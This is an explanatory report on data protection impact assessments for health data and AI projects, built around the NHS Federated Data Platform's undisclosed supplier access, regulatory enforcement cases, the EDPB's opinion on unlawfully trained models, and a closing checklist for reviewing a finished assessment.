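The NHS Federated Data Platform connects data that NHS organisations hold in different systems. Powell (2026) reports in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that a consortium led by the American software company Palantir won the contract in November 2023. One part of the platform, the National Data Integration Tenant (NDIT), is a store where NHS England collects identifiable records and prepares them for use elsewhere. The 2026 dispute was about this store, not a trained model.

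NHS England's *FDP Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2025) says that "Only NHSE Staff" with a genuine need would join the group with access to directly identifiable data, but some staff at NHS England's suppliers also had access. The assessment had the usual signs of thoroughness. It runs to 48 pages and went through 20 numbered versions between April and July 2025. The National Data Guardian and the ICO commented on drafts, and NHS England's DPO reviewed one.

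A careful reader of the DPIA could have found clues. It mentions engineers who need access to data, but that passage does not make clear who employs them. None of the 15 risks it lists mentions supplier staff, although one concerns NHS England's own employees gaining more access than usual. The risk table still contains the template's instruction to amend or delete its entries and add specific ones.

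NHS England published the DPIA on 9 January 2026. The 15 May minutes in NHS England's *Data Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026) record that, after press reports about supplier access, the programme told an advisory group that the DPIA contained an error. Members asked for a clearer account of when suppliers could see data and what working "under instruction" meant when an engineer connected remotely.

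On 3 June the National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, stated publicly that her office had reviewed the DPIA and had not known about the contractors' access. She had written to the programme for an explanation. NHS England admitted the error and apologised in its *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification*. Three Palantir engineers had administrative access to support the system around the clock. As of 15 June, another 33 engineers from various suppliers had access limited to particular projects. NHS England wrote that engineers could see identifiable records but did not do so routinely, and that it audited activity every month and rechecked administrative access every three months.

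These are reasonable controls, and the store held only a small number of datasets at the time, including cancer waiting times. But NHS England wants it to take over most of the data flows from an older national system, so a mistake about access would affect many more patients later. In her update of 28 July, the National Data Guardian (2026) noted NHS England's view that the access was technically necessary, but added that her office, which has no powers to investigate, could not verify this independently.

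The headline of Stan (2026), *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data*, goes further than the evidence, because NHS England admitted a mistake and its reply does not show that anyone meant to conceal the access. For Article 35(11), the timing of the mistake matters more than intent. Byrne treated it as a change to a programme decision that nobody had told her about. The government, in an answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *NHS*, denied that supplier access had broadened and called it an established operational requirement. If the government is right, the DPIA was already wrong when NHS England approved it, and a review that looked only for recent changes would have missed the error.

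Correcting the error took longer than admitting it. In June the revised DPIA was still going through internal approvals, and in August the publication page for NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform data protection impact assessment* (2026) still had a notice that the document was under review. By then NHS England had updated the privacy notice and its public answers to common questions, which was sensible because patients are more likely to read those.

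The affair may also have affected medical research. In June the advisory group heard that National Data Opt-Outs had recently increased, possibly because of the press coverage. Opting out does not remove anyone from the Federated Data Platform, which according to NHS England uses data only for direct care or in anonymous form. But it does keep a patient's confidential records out of projects such as the readmission model. People who opted out in protest at the platform may therefore have removed their records from those projects instead.

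In October, Byrne advised the minister to give trust substantial weight when choosing suppliers of health data systems, but did not recommend what to do about this contract (National Data Guardian, *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP*, 2026). *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026), written for the campaign group Foxglove, reports that ministers confirmed in November that the contract would continue until 2029.

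A training project can make the same mistake, because it also relies on people who maintain the computers. The invented hospital's data map lists "system administrators" for the training set without naming their employer. If they work for a cloud company, the hospital has a processor missing from its DPIA, and perhaps from its section 251 application. The outside reviewers could not discover this by reading the document, so somebody has to export the list of accounts from the system and compare the two.

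### How good completed DPIAs are

There is little research on the accuracy of DPIAs. Iwaya and colleagues, in *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (2024), found 45 studies of how organisations use privacy impact assessments. Only four were quantitative, and many of the 28 qualitative studies they appraised had weak methods. Nobody can therefore say what share of health DPIAs contain a serious error. A useful study would check a few factual statements from each of a sample of published DPIAs against contracts and system permissions.

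Ireland's Data Protection Commission has seen many more drafts than most regulators. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025, when companies voluntarily discussed about 180 AI products and services with it before launch. AI accounted for 25% of the commission's engagement with controllers by May 2026, and 79% of that AI engagement concerned generative AI, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. Most of the AI engagements ended with recommendations, according to the commission's *DPC AI Insights Report*.

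The most common weakness seems to be in explaining the processing to the people affected. Transparency came up in 72% of the supervision decisions, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). The pitfalls included notices that were hard to find, did not address users, or sat in features people never used. Some companies had reasons for saying little, such as not wanting to help fraudsters evade detection. The commission also told controllers that explaining the processing afterwards does not make up for failing to do so beforehand. For the readmission project, a notice in a patient app is therefore not enough if most of the older patients have never opened the app.

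These figures come mainly from large technology companies, which have their European headquarters in Ireland and whole departments for this work, so they give little evidence of how often hospitals get their DPIAs wrong. But they show how much a regulator can see if it invites organisations to approach it early, whereas the ICO's formal consultations bring in only a handful of DPIAs a year.

Approval practices can also let errors through. The September 2025 minutes in NHS England's *FDP Data Governance Group* (2025) show that the group approved one of the platform's DPIAs on condition that the team address members' points. This avoids another meeting over small corrections, but the NDIT assessment went through nine more versions after the same group approved it. Readers can learn little about the final text from a signature on an early draft.

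### Enforcement in health

Regulators have rarely punished a health body for a poor DPIA alone. They usually discover that an assessment is missing while investigating something else, as the ICO did at the Royal Free.

The closest case to the readmission project comes from Italy, where the regulator fined three local health authorities in Friuli Venezia Giulia €55,000 each in December 2022. They had used an algorithm to identify patients at high risk of complications from Covid-19 without a valid legal basis, adequate information for patients or a DPIA. The regulator fined them even though the purpose was preventive care, and also ordered them to delete the resulting data.

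In July 2020, after the campaign group Open Rights Group threatened legal action, the Department of Health and Social Care admitted that it had launched England's Covid-19 Test and Trace programme without a DPIA. Speed mattered in a pandemic, but the programme collected details of infected people and their contacts across the country.

A wrong assumption can be as damaging as a missing document. In September 2024 the French regulator, CNIL, fined the software company Cegedim Santé €800,000 for processing health data without authorisation. The company had treated the data as anonymous when they were only pseudonymised. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London found a police force's DPIA for facial recognition inadequate because the force had wrongly assumed that its use did not infringe the right to private life. A hospital that relies on an untested claim of anonymity risks the same criticism,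 even if it completes the rest of the form carefully.

These sums are small compared with the largest data protection fines. Ireland alone imposed €530.77 million in fines in 2025, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). Nearly all of that came from one decision against TikTok about data transfers. For a hospital or a start-up, an order to stop using a model could cost more than the fine.

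### When the training was unlawful

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 sets out what regulators may do about a model trained on unlawfully processed data. They can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that is not possible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. Any order must be proportionate, and regulators may consider whether the developer can fix the problem in another way, such as by retraining the model.

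What happens to later use depends on whether the model still contains personal data:

- *The developer uses a model that contains personal data.* The regulator decides case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful.
- *Another organisation uses it.* That organisation should have made an appropriate check before deploying the model, including where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach.
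- *The model is truly anonymous.* The GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, so the earlier breach should not make that operation unlawful. The law still covers any new patient's data that someone enters.

The company in the readmission project should therefore ask for the DPIA, the approvals and the attack tests before it builds the model into a product. A contractual promise from the hospital that everything was lawful would help the company recover money, but the company would still need to check.

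The rule for anonymous models can be criticised because a developer could break the law during training and still keep the product. The EDPB answers that regulators can act against the original breach and should closely examine any claim of anonymity. An English hospital would also have to consider its duty of confidentiality, since making a model anonymous afterwards does not undo an unauthorised disclosure of records to the people who trained it.

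Orders to delete models have some precedent in the United States. In a 2022 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had improperly collected from children. In Ireland, the social media company X agreed to stop using EU users' data for AI training and to delete the datasets (Simmons & Simmons, *DPC 2024 Annual Report*, 2025), although deleting a dataset does not remove anything from a model already trained on it.

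### A checklist for a finished file

These questions are for someone who receives the file after others have approved it, such as a board member, a new DPO or a buyer's lawyer. Answering most of them requires a second document, because the reader may not be able to tell from the DPIA alone whether a statement is true.

1. *Did the hospital finish the DPIA before any data moved?* Compare the approval date with the first transfer in the system log. The Royal Free's assessment came too late, and Test and Trace started without one.
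2. *Who can open the records today?* Ask for the current list of accounts, with each person's employer. NHS England overlooked its suppliers' engineers.
3. *Do all the documents give the same purpose?* Include the data agreement and the press release. Foresight's title and its statement of public benefit did not match.
4. *Which organisation is responsible for the DPIA?* Look for a named controller and a named person there. With Foresight, outsiders still cannot tell who had this job.
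5. *What calculation supports the word "anonymous"?* Replacing names with codes was not enough for Cegedim Santé.
6. *Which model file did the testers attack, and how did the most exposed patients fare?* Average results hid highly vulnerable patients in every dataset that Knolle and colleagues studied.
7. *Which version did each reviewer see?* List the changes made since then. The NDIT assessment changed nine times after its governance group had approved it.
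8. *Are the risks specific to this project?* Leftover template instructions are a bad sign, and so is a risk table for a trained model that never mentions memorisation.
9. *Which safeguard lowered each risk score?* If nobody can name one, the team may have changed the number to avoid consulting the regulator.
10. *Does the ethics application match the DPIA?* Compare what each says about identifiability and the company's copy. The committee takes the applicant's account on trust.
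11. *Where would patients have seen the notice, and when?* Transparency was the recurring problem in the Irish review, and GPs learned about Foresight from the publicity.
12. *What happens to the model, and to every copy, after an erasure request?* A plan that covers only the dataset leaves the model unchanged.
13. *When did someone last compare the DPIA with the working system, and who has to correct it?* NHS England's public page still showed the NDIT assessment as under review three months after the programme had reported the error.
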